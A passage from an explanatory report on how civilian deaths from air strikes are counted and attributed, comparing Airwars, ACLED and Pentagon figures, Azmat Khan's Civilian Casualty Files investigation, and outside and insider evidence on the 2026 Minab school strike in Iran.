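That is the highest of several totals the same archive supports. Russian and Syrian pilots often flew the same types of aircraft, dropped the same munitions and went on joint patrols. People on the ground could see that a jet had bombed them but often could not tell whose it was, so many incidents have two suspects. Airwars' *Russian Military in Syria* separates the deaths by strength of evidence, and an earlier Airwars tally, from 2021, adds the Contested incidents.

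| Which incidents count | Civilians killed |
|---|---|
| Fair or Confirmed | 4,373–6,468 |
| Fair, Confirmed or Contested (2021 tally) | at least 14,216 |
| All allegations | 15,687–25,144 |
| Deaths that Russia accepts | 0 |

Of the roughly 5,000 incidents, 1,373, a little over a quarter, fell into the first row. The first two rows differ mostly in how certain it is which air force was responsible, so a Contested incident may still have a well-documented death toll. The larger numbers can reasonably be used to estimate how many civilians died in air attacks on rebel-held Syria, but a prosecutor trying a Russian commander would have to start from the smallest.

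### Iran: a fast count of incidents

The 2026 war spread well beyond Iran in the 40 days before its first ceasefire. In June, Airwars announced findings on 1,000 incidents of harm across 14 countries. The countries included Gulf states that Iran had attacked, so the project covered harm from several forces, not only from American and Israeli bombing.

The figure of 1,000 is a useful measure of how widely the harm spread, but it is not a death toll. *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), a joint report by Airwars and two other groups, shows how monitors divide the work. By 23 March, Airwars had identified at least 130 incidents in Iran, while one of its partners, Human Rights Activists in Iran, had counted at least 1,443 civilians killed there, including 217 children.

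Far fewer incidents had passed review by July, when Airwars' *Civilian Casualty Archive* listed 76 published incidents in Iran, fewer than researchers had identified in the first month. Many of the 1,000 were therefore probably still "researched" rather than "assessed", and their details could change.

Airwars can publish quickly when it prioritizes a case. Airwars' *Iran* includes a record published on 3 September 2026 about alleged US strikes two days earlier on a wedding in Bandar-e Kuhestak, a town in southern Iran. It lists five dead, two children and three women, and 67 to 74 injured, and mentions a telecommunications tower 360 to 430 feet from the celebration. The location line names both Hormozgan and Isfahan, provinces that do not share a border. Airwars asks readers for corrections partly because of small errors like this.

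### How the counts compare with official ones

Airwars' counts can be compared fairly directly with the Pentagon's for the US campaign against the Houthis in the spring of 2025. Airwars found at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents over seven weeks, nearly as many as in the previous 20 years of US strikes in Yemen. The Pentagon has accepted civilian deaths in three of those incidents: the five in Sanaa, 80 in strikes on the port of Ras Isa on 17 April, and 68 at a detention centre. Airwars had counted at least 84 deaths at Ras Isa, where most of the dead were port staff.

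The three admissions cover 153 deaths, about two-thirds of Airwars' minimum count for the campaign, but only a tenth of its incidents. The remaining disagreement is mostly about strikes that killed a few people each.

The gap was far larger in Raqqa, the Syrian city that the US-led Coalition helped local forces capture from the Islamic State group between June and October 2017. In April 2019, Amnesty International and Airwars announced that Coalition attacks had killed more than 1,600 civilians there. The Coalition had accepted 159, about a tenth as many. Airwars contributed its records of local reports to the joint count, while Amnesty's researchers visited more than 200 strike sites and interviewed more than 400 witnesses and survivors.

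The evidence is stronger for some deaths in the joint count than for others, but Amnesty confirmed 641 of the victims' names in Raqqa itself, four times the Coalition's count. Islamic State fighters also killed residents with mines and sniper fire, so the researchers had to separate those deaths from the ones caused by bombs and shells. Attribution was otherwise easier than in the rest of Syria because the Coalition carried out nearly all the air strikes on the city during the battle.

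The US military later gave Airwars the coordinates of nearly all the incidents it had accepted in Iraq and Syria. Al Jazeera's *US military releases data on civilian harm in war on ISIL* reports that these comprised 341 incidents and roughly 1,400 deaths between 2014 and 2019. The joint count for one city over four months exceeds that official total for two countries over about five years.

### How Airwars differs from ACLED

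ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) is the best-known database of political violence, and journalists often quote it alongside Airwars. It records events such as battles, bombardments, riots and protests across most of the world. During the Iran war it counted attacks whether or not they hurt anyone. Arab News' *Iran, Lebanon bore brunt of missiles and drones launched during war* reported that ACLED had recorded about a hundred incidents in Syria, most of them Iranian missiles and drones that Israel had intercepted. Airwars would record an interception only if somebody reported that the debris had harmed civilians.

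This breadth makes ACLED better for comparing countries or following the pace of a war. The Explosive Weapons Monitor, a research project run by a network of non-governmental organisations, used data from ACLED and another group, Insecurity Insight, to count civilian deaths from explosive weapons. Common Dreams reports that the Monitor counted at least 22,616 such deaths across 65 countries and territories in 2025. Airwars could not have produced this total because it covers only 12 conflicts.

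ACLED is less useful than Airwars to a family or a military investigator. It gives each event a single fatality estimate, which may combine fighters with civilians, and it does not list the victims. An Airwars record includes a minimum and maximum death toll, a grade, the archived sources and any names researchers can find, which is enough for somebody to reopen the case. Their counts for the same day can also differ without either being wrong, because ACLED may count an hour of shelling as one event while Airwars has separate records for three houses.

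### Can anyone judge a strike without the strike log?

Armed forces often reply that outsiders lack the information to judge a claim. The Pentagon has attributed its lower totals partly to operational data and intelligence that outside groups cannot see. A strike log can show that no aircraft was near a village that day, or that the bomb belonged to an ally. Surveillance video may show that a man his neighbours call a shopkeeper was carrying a rocket launcher.

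The objection is strongest on attribution, as the Syrian totals show. It also points to a weakness in the Fair grade, which requires a likely or confirmed action by a force "in the near vicinity". Airwars warns that the Coalition usually named only the largest town in the area when it announced strikes, and that one announced "strike" could mean a single bomb or dozens. A researcher could therefore match a real explosion to the wrong attack. However, the vagueness comes from the armed forces' own announcements, and they could remove much of it by publishing coordinates, as the US military eventually did for the incidents it had accepted.

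The log shows only what the pilot could see of who was in the building, and the US military has relied heavily on outsiders for the rest. Airwars cites a United Nations finding that Airwars submissions were the basis for more than 70 per cent of US internal inquiries into civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria since 2014. Airwars had also referred all three Yemen incidents that the Pentagon accepted, and the official death tolls for Sanaa and Ras Isa were close to those from outside sources. These cases show that people without the log can identify genuine incidents and come close to the death toll, but because the military chose which cases to accept, they do not prove that Airwars was right about the others.

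Outsiders have sometimes also worked out which ally dropped a bomb. In a joint investigation in 2023, the Guardian and Airwars found evidence of at least six strikes in Mosul that were probably British and that killed or injured civilians. Airwars also filed a freedom of information request for details of the one civilian death the British government admits. The government refused, and Airwars challenged the refusal at a tribunal.

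## What did survivors and the Civilian Casualty Files reveal?

Airwars can record only the deaths somebody mentions online. In Qaiyara, a town south of Mosul in northern Iraq, an air strike during the war against the Islamic State group brought a staircase down on children who had run under it to hide. Riam, aged 8, and Daoud, aged 5, died. No public database contained their deaths, and the US-led Coalition had not investigated them. Khan and Gopal learned of the deaths while reporting *The Uncounted* (2017), because they were visiting every bombed house in the town centre and the children's mother came out to talk.

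The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal worked together before Khan led the New York Times investigation known as the Civilian Casualty Files. Their joint work and the later investigation both depended on reliable accounts from people who had lived under the bombing.

### How Khan took testimony

The Pulitzer Prizes' web page about the Times series, *Finalist*, reproduces a magazine article in which Khan describes her procedure. Before visiting a strike site, she compared satellite images from before and after the attack and collected local posts and videos. She told nobody at the site that she was coming. She avoided messaging witnesses she had found on Facebook, because word might spread and people might agree on a story before she arrived.

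At the site she asked open questions, such as whether a bomb had ever hit the building nearby, because asking "Was a man pushing a cart killed here?" would have planted the detail. People seldom remembered dates, so she had them place a strike before or after a public event, such as a religious holiday or the arrival of Iraqi troops. If she had the military's account, she didn't share it at first.

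She could then compare survivors' accounts with the military's. In Mosul, a man described unprompted how a missile missed an Islamic State member in a wheelchair and a second hit him as he fled. The military's report on its own footage described the same scene, which had never appeared on social media. A match like that is much stronger evidence than a witness agreeing with something the interviewer has just said.

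Khan also looked for several eyewitnesses to each strike, though she couldn't always interview them separately. In Zanjili, a neighbourhood of Mosul, residents gathered round her computer to name the people in an Islamic State video of the aftermath. Neighbours who watch a video together may settle on a name that one of them got wrong. Khan followed up one identification, of a frightened girl in a hospital, and found the girl living across the city with a deep scar on her leg.

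Khan's team checked accounts against the wreckage, death certificates, identity cards and hospital records. In Barang, a village in southern Afghanistan that she visited in 2021, people asked her where they could get a death certificate, and her team looked for gravestones in the desert instead. The 15 households she visited had lost an average of five civilian relatives each, mostly to air strikes, and few of the incidents were in United Nations counts. In GIJN's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*, Khan warns that even excellent databases have large gaps in places with no internet or official records.

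### What witnesses know, and what can mislead them

Neighbours know who was indoors, which satellite images and drone videos usually cannot show. In June 2016 a strike on a motorcyclist near Mosul University killed five civilians and wounded four. The casualties included people under a fruit seller's tarpaulin, an ice cream shop's awning and the trees of a courtyard. The military reported two injured, both of whom it had seen in the video before the strike.

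Neighbours may also know whether fighters were there. The military said it had bombed the house in Zanjili because Islamic State members were launching small drones from it. Residents agreed, and told Khan that the fighters had thrown a family out and flown the drones for three days while local children came to watch. The military had counted two dead pedestrians. Khan documented ten deaths and seven injuries before she moved on, with more names still to trace. Because the residents agreed with the military's reason for the strike, their evidence on the death toll is easier to believe.

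Witnesses usually cannot explain why a bomb hit a particular house. In Al Tanak, on the edge of Mosul, neighbours told Khan that a strike had killed 11 members of one family. They suggested that the attackers had noticed a parked motorcycle or an engine stripped for parts, or had meant to hit a house across the street that fighters had already left. A relative thought a drone might have picked up the heat of the bread oven on the roof.

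Witnesses also misremember details. After a strike on an electrical substation in Mosul in April 2015, a witness correctly said that three bombs had fallen, but wrongly said that the third had landed a quarter of an hour after the second and failed to explode. The military cited discrepancies in the eyewitness accounts when it rejected the allegation. It reversed that decision after the Times visited and reported at least 18 civilian deaths. A witness's error about timing is weak evidence that nobody died, especially when graphic videos of the victims are on YouTube.

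Survivors may also have reasons not to tell the whole truth. Some asked Khan about condolence payments, and she told them that she was a journalist and couldn't obtain any. In Iraq, survivors could be suspected of belonging to the Islamic State group, which gave them a strong motive to deny that fighters had been nearby. Villagers in Barang gave their accounts just after the Taliban returned to power, when blaming American aircraft was probably safer than blaming the new rulers.

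Interviewers also meet only some of the people affected. Khan told Airwars that her Iraqi interviewees leaned towards the government, if anything, because the authorities had allowed them to return home. Relatives of Islamic State members had fled or were in detention or camps, so Gopal thought the survey left out many of the members' children who had died.

### The ground survey of 2017

Human rights groups had usually investigated a few strikes at a time, often because someone had already reported deaths. This method cannot show how often strikes kill civilians, because it leaves out the strikes that hit only fighters. Khan and Gopal tried to visit every strike in a defined area, whatever it had hit.

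The journalists chose three areas of Nineveh province that the Islamic State group had recently lost, to cover settlements of different sizes. Downtown Shura was a small provincial town that had largely emptied during heavy fighting, downtown Qaiyara was a suburban municipality, and Aden was a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. The journalists mapped the damage street by street and checked it against satellite images. They excluded houses that ground fighting had wrecked or that residents had demolished in revenge against Islamic State members.

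At each of the 103 remaining sites, they worked out which air force was responsible and what it had probably targeted. They dug for bomb fragments and searched the rubble for weapons, Islamic State literature and the remains of fighters. They also mapped the houses where Islamic State members had lived and obtained more than 100 sets of coordinates for the group's suspected sites, which informants had passed on. Local officials, security forces or health workers then confirmed every civilian death. To reduce bias, Khan varied her companions, who included a blacksmith and later federal police officers. The police escort may have made some witnesses more careful.

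In the survey, one strike in five had killed a civilian. The Coalition attributed civilian deaths in Iraq to 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes there, or about one in 157. Comparing the two rates gives the survey's best-known result, that strikes killed civilians about 31 times as often as the Coalition admitted.

Both the Coalition and the Iraqi air force had bombed the three areas, so Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates of all 103 sites to US Air Force analysts, who compared them with the Coalition's strike log. The analysts classed a site as probably hit by the Coalition if the log listed a strike within 50 metres of it.

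| Sites counted as Coalition strikes | Number | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged strike | 30 | 6 | at least 21 |
| Within 600 metres of a logged strike | 65 | 15 | at least 54 |

The rate is 20 per cent in the first row and 23 per cent in the second. Thirty strikes is a small sample, and if the true rate were one in five, chance could easily produce between two and ten deadly strikes. But even two in 30 would be about ten times the Coalition's rate.

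The multiple of 31 is less secure than the finding that the Coalition was missing deaths. Khan and Gopal compared three built-up areas with the whole of Iraq, where many bombs presumably fell on trenches and vehicles far from any home. The rate also varied between places. In downtown Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes were deadly, which suggests a much lower rate in the other two areas combined. Other features of the sample probably made the estimate too low. It left out western Mosul, where the fighting may have killed the most civilians, and it ended before a rule change in December 2016 allowed more commanders to call in strikes. Gopal also thought the Coalition had better informants in Nineveh than in Anbar, another province it bombed heavily. Khan has since said that the same rate persisted across tens of thousands of later strikes, but a survey of three areas is not enough to establish that.

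The journalists found 75 civilian deaths in all, and the Coalition had acknowledged none of them. More than a month before publication, they sent the Coalition names, photographs and witnesses' contact details for the cases close to logged strikes. Three weeks after publication, the Coalition had not replied about those cases.

The survey also partly explained the deaths. The journalists found an Islamic State target close to about a third of the deadly strikes, but could find no target at all for about half. Near Qaiyara's rail yard, a strike killed a couple and three of their four children. Khan and Gopal traced the local official who had called in the strike. He had seen a mortar under some trees and sent the coordinates, but fighters moved it before the bomb fell. This explanation came from one of the Coalition's main sources in the town.

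### Getting the files

One survivor's case led Khan to the Pentagon's records. In September 2015 the Coalition bombed the Mosul homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, killing Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. It posted a video that described the target as a car-bomb factory. Khan requested the military's assessment under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone ask federal agencies for documents. She asked for a quick answer because suspicion of Islamic State ties put Razzo in danger, and within months she received a dozen partly blacked-out pages.

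They showed that the Coalition had watched the houses for 95 minutes in total over several weeks. Analysts had treated someone opening a gate for a guest as typical of an Islamic State headquarters. They took the absence of women as further confirmation, although women in Mosul rarely went out under the group's rule. The Coalition had privately concluded in October 2015 that it had probably killed civilians there. It left the deaths out of its public count for more than a year, which a spokesman blamed on an administrative oversight.

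Khan began requesting other assessments in March 2017. US Central Command, which ran the air war, refused to speed up any of the requests. In June 2018, lawyers from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American group that represents journalists, sued on her behalf. The first batch of assessments arrived that October. By December 2021, the Times had 1,311 of the at least 2,866 assessments that the military had written about strikes in Iraq and Syria. They ran to more than 5,400 pages.

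These files contain the Pentagon's own assessments of civilian harm. Officers marked an allegation "credible" if a strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties, and they marked 216 this way. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) tested the assessments through visits to 60 of the credible sites and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. Coordinates that the military had given to Airwars helped Khan find the sites. She could identify the location and find survivors or witnesses at 35 of the 60 credible sites, but could not verify what had happened at the other 25.

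### Tokhar

Shortly before 3 am on 19 July 2016, American special operations forces bombed the edge of Tokhar, a riverside hamlet in northern Syria. They had watched what they took to be Islamic State fighters travelling in pickup trucks to three "staging areas" where they believed no civilians were present. The sites were about two kilometres from where US-backed Syrian forces were fighting the group. Believing that the fighters were preparing a counterattack, the Americans hit the three sites and five vehicles and reported killing 85 fighters.

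Reports of a large civilian death toll appeared online almost at once. The task force that had carried out the strike investigated and concluded that between seven and 24 civilians might have died, "intermixed" with the fighters. It found no negligence or wrongdoing and no need for further action, and the military authorized no condolence payments.

Khan reached Tokhar in December 2018, after months of persuading Turkey to let her cross the border. Villagers told her that every night for a month, about 200 people had walked to the edge of the hamlet to sleep in four houses, as far as possible from the fighting. They knew of no Islamic State presence near the houses. Drones had circled overhead for weeks, which reassured the villagers because they assumed the Coalition could see who they were.

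She listed the dead house by house from survivors' accounts, then spent months checking the names against online material, local journalists and other sources. More than 120 villagers had died. Recovering the bodies took nearly two weeks because so few young men were left, and the villagers never found some of the bodies. Saif Saleh, who was eight, woke with his arm under the rubble, and his parents called in every favour to raise 6,000 dollars for a skin graft.

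On the evening of her visit, Khan found the military's assessment of Tokhar in her email, but it was only a cover page. More pages, mostly blacked out, arrived two years later. According to these pages, the estimate of seven to 24 civilian deaths was based on analysis after the strike and reports from Syrian forces allied with the United States. Nothing in the released pages suggests that the investigators spoke to anyone who had been in the houses. Villagers might have kept quiet about a fighter among the dead, so a civilian count based on their testimony could be slightly too high. If the full toll were counted, Tokhar would be the deadliest incident for civilians that the United States had admitted in its air war against the Islamic State group.

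### What the assessments missed

The Times analysed the assessments together, which military officials admitted they had not done. It then compared the military's records with what its reporters had found on the ground.

| Finding | Pentagon's records | Sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers mistook civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, with nearly a third of the casualties |
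| Attackers failed to detect civilians | About a fifth of cases | 37% of cases, with nearly three-quarters of the casualties |
| The bomb set off a second explosion, for example in a weapons store | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| Children were among the dead or injured | 27% of cases | 62% of cases |

The categories overlap, so the percentages do not add up to 100. The sites are not a random sample, and a strike that killed many people is easier to find years later than one that killed a passer-by, which may account for part of the gap. It can't explain the whole gap, because the military had also undercounted the dead in the same incidents. Where journalists or aid groups had already investigated on the ground, the military's tolls roughly matched theirs. In the other credible cases, the Times found nearly twice as many casualties as the military had.

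More than half of the credible cases involved one or two people who walked or drove into the target area after the aircraft released the weapon. Officials often describe these deaths as unavoidable, and they are the kind of error the military's own cameras are most likely to record. But they made up only 10 per cent of the casualties the military acknowledged. The causes of the larger tolls, such as families asleep indoors, were mostly invisible from above.

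The records contain no finding of wrongdoing and no disciplinary action, and fewer than 12 per cent of the credible cases include a recommendation for a full investigation. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, replied that an honest mistake based on the best available information is not in itself grounds for discipline. This is a fair statement of the law, but in most cases nobody ordered the investigation needed to establish whether the information was the best available.

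### How assessors dismissed allegations

In 1,311 assessments, military investigators visited a strike site once and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases. Urban said visits might be impossible in hostile territory, but many of the places were no longer hostile by the time Khan went to them, and Razzo had taken his evidence to the US embassy in Baghdad himself.

Assessors usually worked through a checklist at a desk. According to the articles reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes, they closed about a quarter of the rejected cases because the claim lacked details such as a precise location or a 48-hour window. They closed more than half of the rejected cases because the strike log showed no matching attack nearby, or so many that they could not tell which one the claim was about.

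The log was often wrong. The Times found many entries more than 500 yards from the real point of impact and one five miles away. One logged "strike" could also cover more than a dozen separate attacks under a single set of coordinates. Khan and Gopal had already seen the effect in Qaiyara. Analysts thought it unlikely that the Coalition had bombed the water plant, because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away, even though the Coalition had posted a video of a direct hit on the plant.

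Times reporters then rechecked 80 assessments using publicly available tools. In a dozen, assessors had missed a location that was easy to find online or had apparently looked in the wrong place. They dismissed a report of more than 30 deaths in Siha, part of western Mosul, because they knew of no such district, though Google Maps listed it as "Sihah". In the Iraqi town of Hit, they searched for "Al-Bab" and "Al-Gharbi" as separate areas, but Al-Bab Al-Gharbi, the Western Gate, is one neighbourhood. After a strike on mourners at a house in Mosul killed 11 people, assessors searched around a cemetery because the report had mentioned a funeral.

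In other cases, assessors relied on video too short to show the victims. A strike in January 2017 killed 16 civilians in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul, including three children of Rafi Al Iraqi. Assessors watched 82 seconds of footage, saw no dead civilians and rejected the claim. Rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed building, for fear of a second strike, so they may have arrived after the recording ended. The Pentagon accepted the deaths in September 2020, after years of follow-up by the Times.

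Some assessors were thorough. When a report mentioned a swimming pool in Raqqa, they used satellite images to find every pool in the city. Christoph Koettl of the Times told GIJN that many reviewers had the right skills and tools, but that staff changed every few months and had too little training and too few language skills. The outcome of an assessment therefore depended heavily on who did it.

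### What people inside the force had written down

Survivors' testimony and satellite images could have established most of the deaths in the series. The assessments also showed what the attackers had seen and believed, because people inside the force had written it down at the time or soon after.

In March 2016, for example, a strike on a suspected chemical weapons plant killed 21 members of an extended family at dinner in Yabisat, in western Mosul. Relatives could tell Khan who had been at the table, but they could not have known that surveillance video had shown ten children playing near the target, or that officers had classed them as passing through. An official from the US Agency for International Development had objected that the children probably lived there, but the officers overruled her, and the strike went ahead three days later.

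According to the file on Al Tanak, observers saw three children on the roof on the day planned for the strike. The targeting team added three children to its estimate of civilian casualties, and the strike went ahead. Afterwards the military counted one injured child and suggested that a claim of 11 civilian deaths might be greatly exaggerated because it came from an Islamic State outlet. Neighbours also counted 11 deaths. The planners had expected to harm children, and the neighbours' testimony shows that they badly underestimated how many people were inside.

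Internal records can also be the only evidence of a death. In Ramadi in November 2015, a drone crew saw someone dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building, and the Coalition bombed the building. A later review found that the object was a person of small stature, probably a child. Khan searched the area in 2021 but found nobody who knew of the strike, and she could not learn the victim's name. The log listed 17 attacks around the city that day under one set of coordinates, so she could not tell which site was the right one.

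Insiders also helped interpret the files. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, told the Times that the military had cut most of his analysis of its casualty assessments from a 2018 study of civilian deaths. Other current and former officials spoke anonymously. The investigation combined survivors' testimony, internal records and insider accounts, and would have been much weaker without any one of them.

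Outsiders, especially Airwars, had prompted most of the records, and about 37 per cent of the credible findings followed earlier investigations on the ground. If nobody complained and the crew noticed nothing, the military had no reason to write an assessment, and Khan had nothing to request. The objection at Yabisat is on file because an official involved in approving the target raised it and somebody recorded it. The logs of an AI-run force would contain an objection like hers only if a person or system had the role of raising one.

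Disclosure laws give only partial access to the files. By the end of 2021, more than half of the known assessments for Iraq and Syria remained unreleased, and officials had blacked out nearly all the location data in those they did release. Khan's requests for the records on Afghanistan had led to a separate lawsuit.

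## What did outsiders and insiders each establish about the Minab school strike?

Khan waited years for the Pentagon's records on Iraq and Syria. After the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, US officials were talking to reporters within a week, while outside investigators were still collecting videos. The officials' accounts and the videos can therefore be checked against each other.

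The missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February 2026, between one and two hours into the war. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military organisation. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

### The first hours

In New Lines Magazine, a journalist who covers Iran from open sources describes learning of the war from a friend's text message, scanning Telegram channels, and finding out within an hour that an air strike had hit the school.

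Iran shut down the internet the same day, and survivors became very hard to reach. Amnesty International could not speak directly to any witnesses or victims' families, and relied on three people outside the country, including a teacher and a Baluchi human rights defender. For weeks, most accounts from survivors reached the outside world through Iranian news agencies.

The fullest account of the morning is the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, which reporters put together in July from video, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 am. Teachers in Minab heard the news and rang parents on landlines to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools were closing. One father collected his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was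 on his way. He left with his son for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. These accounts explain why the building was still full and why parents were among the dead, which no satellite image could have done.

The parents at the gate knew the building was a school but could only guess whose missile had hit it. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which is based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. An official told the Associated Press that the military knew it had struck the area but needed time to verify that it had hit a school.

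### Counting and naming the dead

The reported toll rose for days and then fell.

| Date | Source | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February, hours after the strike | Iranian state broadcaster | 40 |
| 28 February, end of the day | Hospital doctors, as a Minab resident relayed it | At least 108 bodies |
| 1 March | Iranian education ministry | 149 pupils |
| March | Iranian authorities and state media | Usually 168, with reports from 165 to 180 |
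| 9 April | Minab's prosecutor | 156, including an unborn child |
| July | Airwars | 157 to 168 |

The early figures were unreliable because many bodies were hard to identify. According to a parliamentary spokesman, rescuers could not at first identify about 40 per cent of them, and forensic staff later needed DNA tests for many. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records an official announcement of 3 March that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, 66 boys and 54 girls. Those two numbers add up to 120, the total the prosecutor gave in April, although he counted 73 boys and 47 girls. Boys studied on the ground floor and girls above them, although many news reports called the building a girls' school. On either official count, most of the dead pupils were boys.

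Airwars (2026) spent months matching names to funeral notices, interviews and family trees. Its record, last updated on 8 October, lists 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Because Airwars does not accept a government's list on trust, its researchers looked for other sources for the 156 people on the prosecutor's list and found them for 152. Airwars used 152 as its minimum toll for a time, and the page still contains that older passage alongside the newer total. An unnamed bus or taxi driver is counted only in the upper figure, because he may already be on the list under his name.

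The Airwars and official lists agree closely. Both have 26 school staff, seven parents and a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door. They differ mainly in the number of children, which is 123 on the Airwars list and 120 on the official one. One of the extra three may be a duplicate, because Airwars lists 121 children by age and then mentions two more boys, one of whom is missing and has almost the same name as an eight-year-old already on the list. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since many of the sources Airwars used to confirm the official names were Iranian news agencies.

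An anonymous website, Iran Today (2026), argued that the Iranian government had inflated the toll because, by its account, the human rights group Hengaw had confirmed only 58 names after three weeks. But the internet was down and many bodies were unrecognisable, so the low count mostly shows how slow the work was, and the later lists support this. The government did keep using the higher number, though. The Associated Press reports that Iran's football team arrived at the World Cup that summer wearing gold "#168" pins, although a prosecutor had reduced the toll to 156 in April.

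The lists also give little information about how many children escaped. Orenstein (2026) estimated in *When Intelligence Fails* that between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school. If so, between half and three-quarters of them died.

### Whose missile?

Iran denied responsibility and blamed the United States and Israel. Israel also denied carrying out the strike. On 4 March, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said only that the Pentagon was investigating. According to NDTV's *Iran School Struck By Tomahawk, Israel Not Known To Have It*, the Associated Press treated the investigation itself as a clue to US responsibility, because the Pentagon's rules call for an assessment once it initially determines that US forces may have harmed civilians.

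Outsiders had several partial clues in the first week. The US public broadcaster NPR was the first to report on satellite images from the company Planet, which suggested a precision strike on seven buildings, according to OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026). The Associated Press later counted at least five. TRT World's *Footage shows US missile hitting near Iranian elementary school* reports that the New York Times found the school was hit at the same time as the base, and that a former US Air Force official told the paper the attackers had most likely misidentified the target. It also reports that BBC Verify found several impact points around both sites. By 7 March Human Rights Watch (2026) had verified 14 videos and photographs from the immediate aftermath and the rescue.

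All of this pointed to an aimed attack on the base, but none of it identified the weapon. Bellingcat's researchers told PolitiFact that this was the main gap in their work at that stage.

Insiders filled the gap first. On 5 March Reuters cited two US officials who said military investigators believed US forces were probably responsible (The Express Tribune, *New video footage links US missile to girls’ school strike in Iran*, 2026). An official told the Wall Street Journal the same, but added that there were signs the building had served as an IRGC headquarters. That claim was at best out of date. The building had once belonged to the base, but outsiders could see from old satellite images that it had been a school for years. If the official's remark had been the only evidence, readers might have concluded that the missile had hit a military target.

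On 7 March President Trump blamed Iran, saying its weapons had "no accuracy whatsoever". The next day Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency released a three-second video of a missile hitting the compound. Trevor Ball, a Bellingcat researcher and former US Army bomb disposal technician, geolocated the video and identified the missile as a Tomahawk. Of the countries in the war, only the US has Tomahawks. Daily Sabah's *Probe points at US for airstrike on Iranian school that killed 165* (2026) calls this the first evidence of the weapon, and adds that US Central Command had already acknowledged firing Tomahawks in the war. Jeffrey Lewis, a global security specialist at Middlebury College, told NPR that the missile looked consistent with a Tomahawk but that the video was too poor to identify it precisely (GBH, 2026).

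The video shows a missile hitting a clinic inside the compound, with smoke already rising from the direction of the school. It proved that the United States had struck the compound that day and refuted the suggestion that only Iranian missiles had been in the air. It did not show what had hit the school, a limit that headlines often left out.

On 11 March the New York Times reported that the military's own inquiry had provisionally found the United States responsible and blamed outdated targeting data. The next day, Human Rights Watch (2026) based its legal argument for reform on those findings, so an outside group was already relying on what insiders had found.

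### Two waves of missiles

Bellingcat kept investigating after the attribution seemed settled, and changed the accepted sequence of events. In late March, Iran's foreign ministry published two more videos. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing*, published on 27 March, traced sightlines past a water tower and other buildings to find where each video was filmed.

The first video was shot from an electricity substation about 2.5 kilometres away. It shows at least ten missiles landing in 50 seconds, with the fourth explosion, 14 seconds into the clip, in the area of the school. The second video shows three Tomahawks hitting the clinic and two buildings on the base. One of these impacts also appears in the 8 March video, filmed from a different angle.

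Shadows suggest that the first video was filmed between 10:30 and 11:30 am and the 8 March video between 1:30 and 2:30 pm. Bellingcat cautiously put the gap at an hour or more, though the two ranges are at least two hours apart. It also found that a Telegram clip of the smouldering school was filmed at about the same time as the first video. So the school was hit in the first wave, and the missile in the 8 March video belonged to the second. Early reports had assumed that the two strikes were moments apart.

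This study strengthens the case against the United States because a stray Iranian missile would have had to land on or beside the school during the same 50 seconds in which ten missiles were hitting the compound, which is very hard to believe. It also weakens the case, since only the second wave is clearly made up of Tomahawks, and Bellingcat could not say whether the fourth missile hit the school or a building about 100 metres away that was also damaged. Central Command told Bellingcat, "We have nothing for you on this," and the foreign ministry did not reply to its request for a longer version of the footage.

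The remnants that Iranian media photographed do not quite close this gap. The New York Times found matches for them in the Open Source Munitions Portal and linked a contract number on one fragment to a Tomahawk contract. Bellingcat agreed that the parts were from a Tomahawk but could not verify where they were found. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times gave an account missing from the public evidence, in which two Tomahawks hit the school building and its grounds.

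Survivors had already described two hits. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class, put the first at about 11:16 am and the second less than a minute later. An 11-year-old girl remembered a gap of a few seconds. A Red Crescent doctor said staff moved pupils to the prayer room and the head teacher phoned parents between the explosions, which suggests a longer interval. The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45. Time estimates based on shadows are accurate only to within an hour, so they can't show which time is right, but the first social media reports, shortly after 11:30, fit Zakeri's better.

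The second hit led some people to accuse the United States of a "double tap", a follow-up strike meant to kill survivors and rescuers. Common Dreams' *'Beyond Evil': Medics Say Iran School Massacre Was Double-Tap Strike* (2026) reported this in the first week, citing paramedics and relatives. Their evidence of two explosions is good, and the officials' account supports it. But the witnesses could not have known what the planners intended, and two missiles assigned to the same building from the start would have looked the same from the schoolyard.

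### Why the school was on the target list

By the time of the strike, anyone with internet access and some money could have seen that the building was a school. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances being built between the school and the base, apparently finished by 2017. A 2018 image shows bright paint, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also operated openly.

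Those images show what a careful attacker could have noticed, but not why this one missed it. Almost everything known about the reasons comes from unnamed officials, mainly those who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. They described an accumulation of small failures rather than a single disastrous decision. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* credits the same findings to Bloomberg News, so the two newspapers are probably relaying one investigation and should not count as separate confirmation.

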